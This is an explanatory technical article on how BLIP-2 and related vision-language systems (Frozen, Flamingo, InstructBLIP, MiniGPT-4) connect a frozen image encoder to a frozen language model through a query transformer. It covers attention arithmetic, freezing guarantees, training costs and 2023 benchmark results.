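# Query transformers between frozen encoders and frozen language models: what the BLIP-2 design lets one control and inspect

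## How a frozen encoder, a query transformer and a frozen language model fit together

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and produces text, such as a caption or the answer to a question about a photograph. Training such a model from scratch takes a lot of compute, and good separate networks for images and for language already exist. It takes less compute to take one of each, leave both unchanged, and train only a small network that carries information from the image network to the language network. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) used this approach at Salesforce Research in *BLIP-2*, and developers have since used it for sound as well as images.

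The *encoder* is a network, trained beforehand, that turns an image or a sound into a list of vectors (ordered rows of numbers). The *language model* is a large network trained on text to predict what comes next. The *connector* sits between them. In BLIP-2 (Li et al.), the connector is the Q-Former, a *query transformer* in which a fixed number of learned vectors gather information from the encoder.

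Training a network means adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A network is *frozen* if its weights stay fixed while some other part trains, though its output still depends on its input. Li and colleagues froze the encoder and the language model to save computation and to guard against catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities that often follows when a network trains on new material.

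### From pixels to encoder vectors

Suppose BLIP-2 is given an image of a dog on grass with a red ball and asked what colour the ball is. Its image encoder is a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into square patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design. In the smaller of the two encoders that Li and colleagues tried, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in all, and each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. A learned matrix turns each patch's values into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The encoder then adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position, because the patch's own vector contains no information about where it was in the image. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front, which makes 257 vectors. The class token's final state can serve as a summary of the whole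 image.

A stack of layers refines these vectors, and the step that matters most here is *self-attention*. Through three learned matrices, every vector in the list yields a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The layer compares the query at one position with the keys at all positions, turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

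$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. The output for the ball's patch can contain information from the dog's mouth or the far corner of the lawn. After some twenty such layers, the vector at position 90 in the list may not draw mostly on the pixels of patch 90, which matters when tracing an answer back to a region of the picture.

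### Two queries and three patches

*Cross-attention* applies the same arithmetic to two lists, taking the queries from one and the keys and values from the other. In the Q-Former, the first list starts as 32 learned vectors, which are part of the connector's weights and so are the same for every image. The second list holds the encoder's vectors.

The following example uses invented numbers small enough to check by hand. It has three patches and two queries, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 2), and leaves out the division by $\sqrt{d}$.

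| | Dog's face | Ball | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Value | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (2, 2) |
| Score with query A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight for query A | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Score with query B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Weight for query B | 0.063 | 0.468 | 0.468 |

Each score is the dot product of the query and the key, and each weight comes from the formula above. The two outputs are then

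$$A:\; 0.665\,(10,0) + 0.245\,(0,10) + 0.090\,(2,2) \approx (6.83,\ 2.63)$$

$$B:\; 0.063\,(10,0) + 0.468\,(0,10) + 0.468\,(2,2) \approx (1.57,\ 5.62)$$

Each output is a mixture of all three patch values, because an exponential is never exactly zero. Neither output equals the value of any single patch. We also can't tell from an output alone which values and weights produced it. A different picture, in which one patch had the value (6.83, 2.63) and received nearly all the weight, would give almost the same output for A.

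Anyone who runs the network can print the weights, so in this toy case one could still tell where A's output came from. This is harder in the real Q-Former, which has cross-attention in every other block and where the 32 queries exchange information through self-attention in every block, so what query B gathered from the ball may end up in query A's output.

The main alternative to a query transformer is a *per-patch connector*, a linear layer or small network that converts each encoder vector separately, giving one output per patch in the same order. A query transformer gives up that correspondence to produce fewer outputs. The Q-Former replaces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers (263,168 in total) with 32 vectors of 768 (24,576 in total). By design, the language model receives information about the image only through these 32 *query outputs*, so it never receives anything they leave out. What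 they leave out depends on training.

### Into the language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token, the *token embedding*, and passes the list of vectors through its own self-attention layers. In the usual kind of model, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. The model then outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

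A linear layer converts each of the 32 query outputs to the width of a token embedding, and the system places the resulting vectors before the question's embeddings. The language model then runs as it would on text. If this works, it gives "red" a high probability. An image-derived vector used as an input embedding in this way is called a *visual token*, though it need not correspond to any entry in the vocabulary.

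Earlier text-only work used vectors of this sort, called *soft prompts*. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put trainable vectors in front of a frozen language model's input and adjusted only those vectors until the model performed a given task. For a model with 11 billion weights, a prompt of five vectors contained 20,480 numbers. With prompts of 100 vectors, the method matched full retraining of that model on a set of language-understanding tasks. BLIP-2's visual tokens enter the language model in the same way, but the connector computes a new set for each image.

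Soft prompts are hard to interpret. Lester and colleagues initialized some of theirs with the embeddings of the answer categories. After training, the nearest vocabulary words were typically still those category names, but the researchers could not interpret what else the prompts had learned.

In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) deliberately built soft prompts whose nearest words were misleading. They trained each prompt to make GPT-2 perform one of five classification tasks while staying close to the embeddings of an unrelated text, and they repeated this for 62 such texts. On four of the five tasks, the nearest words matched the unrelated text with an overlap score of at least 94%, while accuracy fell by 2% or less. On one set of film reviews, it fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. The experiment shows that nearest words can be wrong about what a vector does, so a reading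 based on them needs other support. Query transformers aren't trained to mislead in this way, so how often their nearest words are wrong in practice remains unknown from this experiment.

### What freezing guarantees

Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, write the frozen language model as a single function $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. The scores for the next token, without and with an image, are

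$$f_\theta(t_1, \dots, t_{l-1}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_\theta(i_1, \dots, i_n, t_1, \dots, t_{l-1})$$

where the $t$'s are token embeddings and the $i$'s are visual tokens. It is the same function with the same weights. If there is no image, there are no $i$'s and the connector plays no part. The system then computes exactly what the original language model would have computed from that text, and the probabilities that come out are the original ones. Nobody needs an experiment to establish this.

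The guarantee covers only the *text-only path*, the route taken by inputs that never pass through the connector. It doesn't cover an input with a blank image, which still sends 32 vectors into the language model. The text must also be the same, including any instruction that the developer adds and the user doesn't see. Numerical precision matters a little, because Li and colleagues stored the frozen weights as 16-bit numbers, which rounds them slightly, but they found no loss of performance.

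*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) is a common way to adapt a language model by training few parameters. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while thin matrices of rank 8 hold 65,536 between them. A developer can truthfully call $W$ frozen even though the layer's function has changed. The change affects text-only input too, unless the software switches off the addition when no image is present.

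The argument does not apply to inputs that include an image. During training on text, the language model received only token embeddings as input vectors. The model of Tsimpoukelli and colleagues has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its token embeddings are at most 32,000 points in a 4,096-dimensional space. A connector can produce vectors anywhere in that space, and the model could behave very differently on them even if it has behaved well on every text that anyone has tried.

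Theoretical results also make it unsafe to infer a frozen model's behaviour on arbitrary vectors from its behaviour on words. As *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) notes, a soft prompt, unlike a written one, doesn't have to match the embedding of a real word at each position. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that written prompts of practical length cannot make a transformer with fixed weights solve every task. They contrast this with earlier proofs that soft prompts can make a transformer reproduce any finite set of answers. These theorems concern what some prompt could do in principle, so they don't predict what a particular connector will do.

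### Frozen and Flamingo

Two systems before BLIP-2 divided the fixed and trainable parts differently. One is *Frozen*, by Tsimpoukelli and colleagues. Its language model, with 7 billion weights, stays fixed, but its image encoder trains from scratch. The encoder reduces the picture to one vector, and a linear map, the connector, turns that vector into two visual tokens. During training, the error signal passes back through the unchanged language model to the encoder. The text-only guarantee holds in full. However, because the encoder and connector train together, there is no fixed set of image vectors to compare with the connector's output.

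*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) froze both the encoder and the language model. Its connector, the Perceiver Resampler, is a query transformer with 64 learned queries that produces 64 outputs for an image or video of any size. These outputs enter the language model through new blocks inserted between its original layers, and do not occupy positions in its input. In each block, the text vectors draw on the 64 outputs by cross-attention and then pass through a new feed-forward layer, a small network applied to each position separately. By Li and colleagues' count, the largest Flamingo had 10.2 billion trainable weights out of 80 billion.

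Vo's (2026) textbook on vision-language models, *From Pixels to Prompts*, suggests that placing visual tokens before the text may be less flexible than cross-attention of this kind when image and text need to interact at several depths. This is plausible, although the self-attention layers of a frozen language model also mix the two at every depth, using weights that were not trained for that purpose.

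Flamingo's extra flexibility also changes how the language model processes text. A gate multiplies each new layer's contribution by $\tanh(\alpha)$, and $\alpha$ starts at zero, so the output initially equals that of the original language model. In the 3-billion-weight version, Alayrac and colleagues saw the gate values move away from zero quickly at all layers. Once they do, the new feed-forward layers change the text's own vectors, whether or not an image came before. A developer could recover the original model by skipping the new blocks for inputs without images, but would have to program this explicitly.

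Both groups also tried training the language model along with the rest of the system and got worse results. In *Frozen*, accuracy on VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, dropped from 29.5% to 24.0%. In the small Flamingo, a combined score over five image and video benchmarks dropped from 70.7 to 62.7, which Alayrac and colleagues attribute to catastrophic forgetting. They may well be right, but all of these benchmarks involve pictures, so the drops are only indirect evidence of how much the language model's ability with text declined.

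### Inspection, control and evaluation

The same three questions apply to every system built on this plan.

Anyone who has the model's weights can print the attention weights, the query outputs and every intermediate vector in the language model. To inspect the model usefully, one must also know which of these numbers can be tied to a statement about the image or the answer, and whether altering them changes the answer as expected. The architecture guarantees that everything from the image passes through a small set of vectors, but not that any single vector has a meaning a person could put into words.

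A developer can retrain or replace the connector and know in advance that the text-only path will stay the same. Changing the language model's own weights, however, can affect every input, with or without an image. A change to the connector that corrects one answer about one image may also affect answers about other images. Whether it does depends on how training distributed the work among the queries, so the developer has to test for it.

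A score for the whole system doesn't show how much each part contributed. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained a second version of *Frozen* in which every image was black, so that it could learn nothing from pictures. It still answered 26.2% of the VQAv2 questions correctly, against 29.5% for the version trained with real images. With four worked examples in the prompt, the figures were 33.3% and 38.2%. Many questions about photographs have a likely answer that can be guessed without the photograph, and a language model trained on enough text will often produce it. Anyone who read only the 29.5% would credit the encoder with many correct answers that the language model could give without it.

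## BLIP-2: training only the part in the middle

In the largest BLIP-2 model, Li and colleagues trained only 108 million of the 12.1 billion weights, or 0.9%. The rest belong to two existing networks, ViT-g and FlanT5-XXL. ViT-g is an image encoder with about a billion weights, and FlanT5-XXL is a language model with 11 billion weights that Google had trained to follow written instructions. BLIP-2 adds only the Q-Former and one linear layer after it.

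### Inside the Q-Former

The Q-Former is a small transformer with two sides, one for the 32 queries and one for text. Li and colleagues initialized it with the weights of BERT-base, a text network from Google that has twelve blocks and works with vectors of 768 numbers. In every block, the queries and the text share one self-attention layer but have separate feed-forward layers. The Q-Former also has a cross-attention layer in every other block, and these layers started with random weights because BERT has none.

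The whole Q-Former has 188 million weights, 80 million more than the 108 million trained in the largest model. The text side probably accounts for the difference, because it is needed only in the first of two training stages. In a network with BERT-base's dimensions, twelve feed-forward layers for text hold about 57 million weights (12 × 2 × 768 × 3,072) and the word embeddings about 23 million (30,522 × 768), for a total of about 80 million.

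With the smaller encoder, the Q-Former's input contains 10.7 times as many numbers as its output. The ratio grows with image size. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned BLIP-2 on visual questions, they used images of 490 by 490 pixels, which give 35 × 35 = 1,225 patches, and the Q-Former still produced 32 outputs. These counts are only a rough guide to how much information the Q-Former loses, because neighbouring patches often have similar content.

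### Stage one: three tasks without a language model

The first stage of training doesn't involve the language model. Li and colleagues gave the Q-Former image-caption pairs and trained it on three tasks at once, with the same weights for all three. The tasks differ in their *attention mask*, which stops some positions from drawing on others by setting the attention weights between them to zero.

| Task | Each query draws on | Each text position draws on | Correct result |
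|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | All queries | All text | The image is more similar to its own caption than to others |
| Text generation | All queries | All queries and earlier text | The next token of the caption |
| Matching | All queries and all text | All queries and all text | "Matched" or "not matched" |

In all three tasks, the queries also draw on the encoder's vectors, and the text never does so directly.

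Take the photograph of the dog with the red ball. In the contrastive task, the Q-Former computes 32 query outputs $z_1, \dots, z_{32}$ from the image alone and one vector $t$ from the caption alone. The similarity between image $I$ and caption $T$ is that of the best-matching query, and the loss compares it with the similarities to all the captions $T'$ in the same batch:

$$s(I,T) = \max_i\, z_i \cdot t, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \frac{\exp(s(I,T)/\tau)}{\sum_{T'} \exp(s(I,T')/\tau)}$$

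Here $\tau$ is a scaling factor, and a corresponding term compares each caption with all the images. The mask stops the queries and the caption from attending to each other, because if the queries could use the caption, they could copy it and the task would be trivial.

The maximum in the formula matters for interpreting individual queries, because only one query has to match the caption. The loss doesn't require the other 31 to contain anything in particular, or a given query to contain the same kind of information for every image.

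In the text-generation task, the Q-Former produces the caption one token at a time. Its text side gets information about the picture only through the queries, so it can't reliably predict "red" unless the queries have extracted the ball's colour.

In the matching task, the model takes an image and a caption together and predicts whether they match. A linear classifier scores each of the 32 outputs, and the average score determines the prediction. Li and colleagues chose mismatched pairs that were hard to tell from real ones. For the dog image, the mismatched caption might describe a blue ball.

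The BLIP-2 paper also tests whether training on text generation improves image-text retrieval, in which the model ranks existing captions without writing any. After fine-tuning with all three tasks, the model ranked the correct caption first for 85.4% of images, compared with 84.5% without text generation. This small gain is consistent with the paper's claim that generating captions makes the queries extract the visual information that the text describes.

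The information the queries learn to keep therefore depends on the captions. If captions of dogs on lawns rarely mention the number of daisies, keeping that number will hardly lower any of the three losses, and the Q-Former may well drop it. Li and colleagues describe the Q-Former as removing irrelevant visual information, but this means information irrelevant to the captions, which a user may still ask about.

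Many of those captions were also machine-written. The training set has 129 million images, 115 million of them from LAION400M, a collection of web images with accompanying text. Li and colleagues used BLIP, an earlier model from their group, to generate ten captions for each web image. They then used CLIP to rank these and the original text by how well they fitted the image, and kept the top two. The information the Q-Former extracts therefore partly reflects what BLIP's captions tend to mention and which captions CLIP tends to score highly.

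### Stage two: captions through the frozen language model

In the second stage, Li and colleagues connected the Q-Former to the language model through the linear layer. The training loss is the usual one for language models, with the 32 visual tokens $i_1, \dots, i_{32}$ placed before the caption $t_1, \dots, t_n$:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{l=1}^{n} \log p(t_l \mid i_1, \dots, i_{32},\, t_1, \dots, t_{l-1})$$

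The loss is high when the language model assigns the caption's words a low probability. Since the language model is frozen, training can lower the loss only by changing the visual tokens.

This is the procedure for OPT, a family of Meta language models trained on ordinary text without instructions. FlanT5 has separate parts for processing an input and generating an output, so Li and colleagues split each caption in two. For example, the input part might receive the visual tokens and "a dog with", and the output part would then have to produce "a red ball".

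*Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) notes that captioning is the only objective in this stage. When BLIP-2 answers a question about a photograph without further training, it combines the language model's existing ability to answer questions with visual tokens optimized to produce captions. These tokens also don't change with the question, a restriction that InstructBLIP, a successor, removed.

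The loss doesn't determine what any single visual token contains. Jian, Gao and Vosoughi (2023), in *Bootstrapping Vision-Language Learning with Decoupled Language Pre-training*, point out that many different soft prompts can make a language model generate the same text. In their extreme example, one prompt uses 32 vectors, and another uses 16 and fills the rest with zeros. Two training runs of BLIP-2 could therefore reach similar scores but distribute the information differently among the 32 tokens, so an interpretation of token 7 in one model may not apply to the other.

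### What freezing saves

A frozen weight needs only 2 bytes of memory, whereas *ZeRO* (2019) counts 16 bytes for each weight trained with Adam, a standard optimizer. Those 16 bytes include 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (how the loss would change if the weight changed), and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running statistics of past gradients. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this count.

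For BLIP-2's largest model, the rule gives these estimates in gigabytes:

| | Training all 12.1 billion weights | Training 108 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Gradients | 24.2 | 0.2 |
| Optimizer state | 145.2 | 1.3 |
| Total | 193.6 | 25.7 |

Li and colleagues trained on A100 GPUs with 40 GB each. The model and its training state take up 25.7 GB, so they would fit on one GPU, while training every weight would require at least five. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines Lab, gives a similar rule of thumb that training all of a model's weights usually takes about ten times as many accelerators as running it.

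Memory alone didn't make freezing necessary, because full training would still have been possible on the 16 GPUs that Li and colleagues used. The method in *ZeRO* splits the weights, gradients and optimizer state among the GPUs, which would reduce the memory needed on each from 193.6 GB to 12.1 GB. Freezing is simpler and uses fewer resources, since the *ZeRO* method requires about 1.5 times as much communication between GPUs.

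The table leaves out *activations*, the intermediate results that the software stores on the way forward because it needs them to compute gradients on the way back. Here freezing saves less. Suppose one layer computes $a_{i+1} = \sigma(W_i a_i)$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Write $\delta_i$ for the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $W_i a_i$. The layer's two gradients are then

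$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_i} = \delta_i\, a_i^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = W_i^{\top} \delta_i$$

The left-hand gradient is used to update the layer's weights, so a frozen layer can skip it. The right-hand gradient is passed back to the previous layer. Because the Q-Former sits before the language model, its gradients must pass back through every layer of the language model, even if those layers are frozen. The backward pass can stop at the Q-Former because the image encoder before it doesn't need training.

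In text models, Sung, Cho and Bansal (2022, *LST*) found that methods which train a few weights inside or in front of a frozen language model reduce training memory by at most about 30%. Software that skips the weight gradients doesn't have to store the $a_i$ for them, but it must still store the values used to compute $\delta_i$. Their main tests used T5-base, a far smaller model than FlanT5-XXL, so activations probably took up a larger share of memory than in BLIP-2.

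Input length also matters because activation memory grows at least in proportion to it. Zheng, Cerisara and colleagues (2025) report in *Ladder Up, Memory Down* that activations often take up the most memory during language model fine-tuning, but their inputs were about 2,000 tokens long. BLIP-2's stage-two inputs are short. With a 20-token caption, its 32 visual tokens make a sequence of 52, whereas a per-patch connector with 257 outputs would make one of 277. The Q-Former's compression therefore saves memory in the language model as well.

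A similar estimate works for computation. Per weight and token, a model needs about two arithmetic operations to run forward, two to pass gradients back and two to compute weight gradients. A frozen language model skips only the last two, so it needs about 67% as much computation as a trained one. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, gives the same percentage for LoRA compared with full training. Alayrac and colleagues measured a similar ratio of 72% in the smallest Flamingo, where a training step took 1.74 seconds with the language model frozen and 2.42 seconds with it trained. The frozen image encoder only runs forward, which takes about a third of the computation needed to train it.

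Li and colleagues report that their largest model took less than six days for stage one and less than three for stage two on a single machine with 16 A100s, or under 3,456 GPU-hours in total. The largest Flamingo was trained on 1,536 of Google's TPU chips for 15 days, or 552,960 chip-hours. The comparison is rough because the chips differ, and Flamingo has a much larger language model and was trained on more data. Neither figure includes training the language model, and BLIP-2's also excludes training its encoder and the models that wrote and ranked its captions.

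Smaller groups could also do this kind of training. Jian and colleagues retrained a smaller BLIP-2 on about 4 million image-caption pairs in a little over three days, using eight workstation GPUs.

### Zero-shot scores in 2023

Li and colleagues tested BLIP-2 on visual questions without training it on any, which they call *zero-shot* evaluation. Besides VQAv2, they used OK-VQA, a benchmark of questions that require knowledge from outside the picture. The scores below are percentages from 2023 and don't indicate what current systems can do. All the BLIP-2 models in the table use ViT-g.

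| System | Language model (weights) | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | 1.4 billion | 49.2 | 41.2 |
| Flamingo | 70 billion | 56.3 | 50.6 |
| BLIP-2 | OPT, 2.7 billion | 52.3 | 31.7 |
| BLIP-2 | OPT, 6.7 billion | 52.6 | 36.4 |
| BLIP-2 | FlanT5-XL, 3 billion | 63.0 | 40.7 |
| BLIP-2 | FlanT5-XXL, 11 billion | 65.0 | 45.9 |

The best BLIP-2 model beat the largest Flamingo by 8.7 points on VQAv2. Li and colleagues stress that it did so with 54 times fewer trainable weights (188 million against 10.2 billion). The results in the table suggest that much of the lead came from the language model rather than the Q-Former. With the same encoder and connector design, replacing the larger OPT model with the smaller FlanT5-XL raised the score by 10.4 points. With either OPT model, BLIP-2 scored below the largest Flamingo.

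Part of the gap between OPT and FlanT5 may come from how the models answer questions rather than from how much information they have about the image. Li and colleagues set text generation to favour short answers, which more closely match the human answers used for scoring. FlanT5 had been trained to follow instructions and was probably better at answering in the expected form. After fine-tuning on visual questions, the gap disappeared, and the larger OPT scored 82.2% against 81.6% for FlanT5-XL.

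The two groups also used "zero-shot" in different senses. Alayrac and colleagues put two example questions with answers, but without their images, into Flamingo's prompt, which shows the model what an answer should look like. But they also removed images from their paired training data that resembled those in VQAv2 and in COCO, the photo collection from which VQAv2 takes its images. BLIP-2's training data included captioned COCO photographs, so it contained the same style of picture as the test. The net effect of these differences can't be calculated, so the 8.7 points shouldn't be read as a measurement of the connector.

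On OK-VQA, the largest Flamingo scored 4.7 points higher than BLIP-2. Li and colleagues suggest this is because Flamingo's language model, with 70 billion weights, contains more knowledge about the world than FlanT5-XXL. Their results partly support this. Moving to a larger language model of the same family added about 5 points on OK-VQA for both OPT and FlanT5, but on VQAv2 it added only 0.3 points for OPT and 2.0 for FlanT5.

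But the smallest Flamingo doesn't fit the explanation. With a language model of 1.4 billion weights, it scored 41.2 on OK-VQA, above BLIP-2 with the 6.7-billion-weight OPT. The smaller language model is unlikely to store more knowledge. Flamingo's advantage may come partly from the example answers in its prompt, its training on whole web pages, or its larger number of trained weights.

### Skipping stage one, and what "forgetting" could mean

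Li and colleagues also trained versions of BLIP-2 without stage one, so the Q-Former had to learn everything from captioning through the frozen language model. Zero-shot VQA scores were much lower with both OPT and FlanT5, and with OPT the score fell sharply as training went on. Li and colleagues call this fall catastrophic forgetting. Jian and colleagues repeat the description and say the forgetting happens in the language model.

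OPT can't literally have suffered catastrophic forgetting, because its weights didn't change during training. It would have answered any text-only question the same way before and after. When Alayrac and colleagues used the term for Flamingo, they had let the language model's weights change. In BLIP-2, only the connector changed, so the drop in performance must come from the visual tokens it produced.

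One possible explanation is that stage two trains only on captions. The visual tokens could become a soft prompt for captioning, strong enough to override the question that follows. Captioning would then keep improving while question answering got worse, even though OPT could still answer questions that didn't follow these tokens.

Alternatively, the Q-Former may have learned something useful about images early on and lost it later, which would be forgetting in the connector. Or training may have become unstable, in which case the captions would have got worse too.

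Any of these could lower the VQA score, but a developer could tell them apart. If the model's captions for new images improve while its answers get worse, instability is unlikely. If the wrong answers look like captions, the visual tokens are probably overriding the question. Restoring an earlier copy of the connector would also bring back the earlier scores, because nothing else has changed. A developer who attributes the problem to forgetting in the language model might try to repair that model, even though its weights are frozen.

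Li and colleagues say that stage one helps by reducing how much the language model must learn about aligning images with text. But the language model is frozen, so it is the connector that has less to learn. An experiment by Jian and colleagues supports this reading. Their retrained BLIP-2, with the smaller OPT and 4 million image-caption pairs, scored 46.8% on the VQAv2 validation set. They then trained a separate network on text alone to turn any caption into a soft prompt from which the frozen OPT could regenerate the caption. While training the Q-Former, they added a loss that pulled its visual tokens towards this prompt.

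The score rose to 51.7% when the extra network trained only on sentences from the same image-caption datasets, and to 52.6% when it trained on 12 million sentences from another collection. Li and colleagues had reached 53.5% with 129 million images. Jian and colleagues used the same encoder, language model and images in all their versions, so the connector's training had been limiting the score.

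A query transformer may not always need a first stage like BLIP-2's. Flamingo trained its connector through the frozen language model from the start, although it also added new layers inside that model and used far more data than BLIP-2.

### Where the image encoder was unfrozen

Li and colleagues kept the encoder frozen in both stages of BLIP-2's main training. Vo describes it as frozen or only lightly tuned in stage one, but they did not tune it at all in that stage. They later unfroze it to fine-tune BLIP-2 for particular tasks. For captioning and visual question answering, they trained the encoder together with the Q-Former and kept the language model frozen. For image-text retrieval, they trained the encoder and the Q-Former without a language model. With ViT-g, unfreezing the encoder raised the number of trainable weights to between 1.1 and 1.2 billion.

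The paper's overview of results is easy to misread because it lists BLIP-2's 188 million trainable weights beside three sets of scores, and only the VQAv2 score comes from a model whose encoder stayed frozen. For the captioning and retrieval scores, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on COCO with the encoder unfrozen, then tested them on other datasets. The number is correct for the main training, as labeled in the caption, but it excludes the encoder weights updated during fine-tuning.

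Unfreezing the encoder doesn't affect the text-only path, which never passes through it. But a researcher who has worked out what the original encoder's vectors represent can apply those findings only to the zero-shot BLIP-2, and would have to check them again for the fine-tuned versions. Some later systems, such as xGen-MM, also trained the language model.

### Limits that Li and colleagues report

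Language models can often pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Li and colleagues gave BLIP-2 examples of visual questions with answers and saw no improvement. They attribute this to the training data, in which each sample has one image and one caption, so it contains no examples of how several image-text pairs relate to each other.

Flamingo's results fit this explanation. The largest Flamingo's score on VQAv2 rose from 56.3% to 63.1% with four examples and 67.6% with 32. Its training data included web pages with several images among the text. When Alayrac and colleagues trained a small Flamingo without those pages, its combined score with four examples fell from 70.7 to 53.4.

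However, the earlier system *Frozen* also trained on single image-caption pairs, and its score rose with four examples. The version trained on black images gained almost as much, so most of the improvement probably came from seeing the form of the questions and answers. FlanT5 already handled questions well, so it may have had less to gain from seeing their form.

Li and colleagues also show wrong answers that they trace to the language model. In one, BLIP-2 attributes a quotation to the wrong person, and in another it gives outdated information about a phone released after the language model was trained. Retraining the connector might change such an answer for a given picture, but it can't update the knowledge stored in the language model.

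Li and colleagues warn that BLIP-2 inherits the language model's tendencies to produce offensive text, repeat social biases and leak private information. To reduce these risks, they suggest guiding the model with instructions or training on data without harmful content. In a system like BLIP-2, however, filtering the image-caption data would change only what the connector learns, because the language model is frozen and would keep anything harmful it learned from its own training text.

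## InstructBLIP: when the question changes what is extracted

BLIP-2's query outputs for an image are the same whatever the user asks. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) also gives the Q-Former the user's question, so that it can extract different information for different questions.

### Text inside the connector

InstructBLIP changes the architecture only slightly, because the Q-Former already processed text in the first stage of BLIP-2's training. The Q-Former now receives the instruction as well as the queries, and the two attend to each other in every self-attention layer. Self-attention comes before cross-attention within a block, so the instruction alters the queries before they first attend to the image. The Q-Former passes only its 32 query outputs to the language model, which also receives the instruction as ordinary text.

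Choraria, Basu and colleagues (2023), in *Semantically Grounded QFormer for Efficient Vision Language Understanding*, write the system as a composition of functions. Let $Q$ be the Q-Former, $t_q$ its learned queries, $v(i)$ the encoder's vectors for image $i$, $p$ the prompt and $f$ the frozen language model. In slightly simplified notation, the two systems compute

$$\text{BLIP-2: } f([\,Q(t_q, v(i)),\ p\,]) \qquad \text{InstructBLIP: } f([\,Q(t_q, v(i), p),\ p\,])$$

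Dai and colleagues applied *instruction tuning* to trained BLIP-2 models, which means training on many tasks described by written instructions. They used 13 datasets, with 10 to 15 instruction templates for most tasks, and kept 13 others for testing. Only the Q-Former's weights changed, so the guarantee for the text-only path still holds.

### MiniGPT-4 keeps the old Q-Former

A month earlier, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) had trained much less of the system in *MiniGPT-4*. They froze BLIP-2's encoder and Q-Former and trained only a single linear layer to connect them to Vicuna, a frozen language model tuned for conversation. Training took about ten hours on four A100 GPUs with 5 million image-caption pairs, then another seven minutes on one GPU with 3,500 detailed descriptions. The instruction reaches only Vicuna, so each image has one set of 32 visual tokens, which a developer can compute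 once and reuse for every question.

These fixed tokens seem to contain more than BLIP-2's short captions express. Zhu and colleagues had ChatGPT judge whether a generated caption covered all the objects and relations in a human-written one. MiniGPT-4's captions did so for 66.2% of 5,000 images and BLIP-2's for 27.5%, although both systems use the same visual components. Some of the difference may come from Vicuna adding likely details that happened to be correct, since the longer captions also named more objects that weren't in the picture.

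Training the Q-Former as well made MiniGPT-4 worse. Accuracy fell from 58.2% to 52.1% on A-OKVQA, a benchmark of questions that need outside knowledge, and from 32.2% to 28.0% on GQA, which tests reasoning about photographs. Removing the Q-Former and mapping the encoder's vectors straight to Vicuna gave scores close to the original model's (56.9% and 33.4%). Zhu and colleagues conclude that one linear layer is enough for their limited training data. InstructBLIP's training data included many questions with answers, while MiniGPT-4's consisted of captions and descriptions. This may be why training the Q-Former helped InstructBLIP but hurt MiniGPT-4.

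### How much the question added in 2023

Dai and colleagues tested the new input by training versions of InstructBLIP in which the question went only to the language model. The table compares these versions with the full system and with BLIP-2 before instruction tuning. The scores are from 2023 and show zero-shot accuracy in percent.

| | FlanT5-XL: BLIP-2 | Tuned, question to language model only | InstructBLIP | Vicuna-7B: BLIP-2 | Tuned, question to language model only | InstructBLIP |
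|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 44.0 | 45.9 | 48.4 | 38.6 | 48.2 | 49.2 |
| ScienceQA | 54.9 | 63.4 | 70.4 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 60.5 |
| IconQA | 45.5 | 45.8 | 50.0 | 39.7 | 41.2 | 43.1 |
| VizWiz | 29.8 | 25.1 | 32.7 | 25.3 | 32.4 | 34.5 |
| iVQA | 40.4 | 47.5 | 53.1 | 27.5 | 36.8 | 52.2 |

Removing the question from the Q-Former's input lowered all ten scores, by 1.0 to 15.4 points. The question accounts for very different shares of InstructBLIP's lead over BLIP-2. On GQA with Vicuna, instruction tuning alone added 9.6 points, and giving the Q-Former the question added only one more. On IconQA, a set of questions about abstract diagrams, tuning alone added 0.3 points with FlanT5-XL, and the question added another 4.2.

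Dai and colleagues say the drop is larger on tasks that need spatial reasoning, as in ScienceQA's school science questions, or reasoning over time, as in iVQA's video questions. The 15.4-point drop on iVQA with Vicuna fits this. But with FlanT5-XL, the largest drop was on VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people, which doesn't obviously need either kind of reasoning. Scores on GQA, which has many questions about spatial relations between objects, dropped relatively little with both language models.

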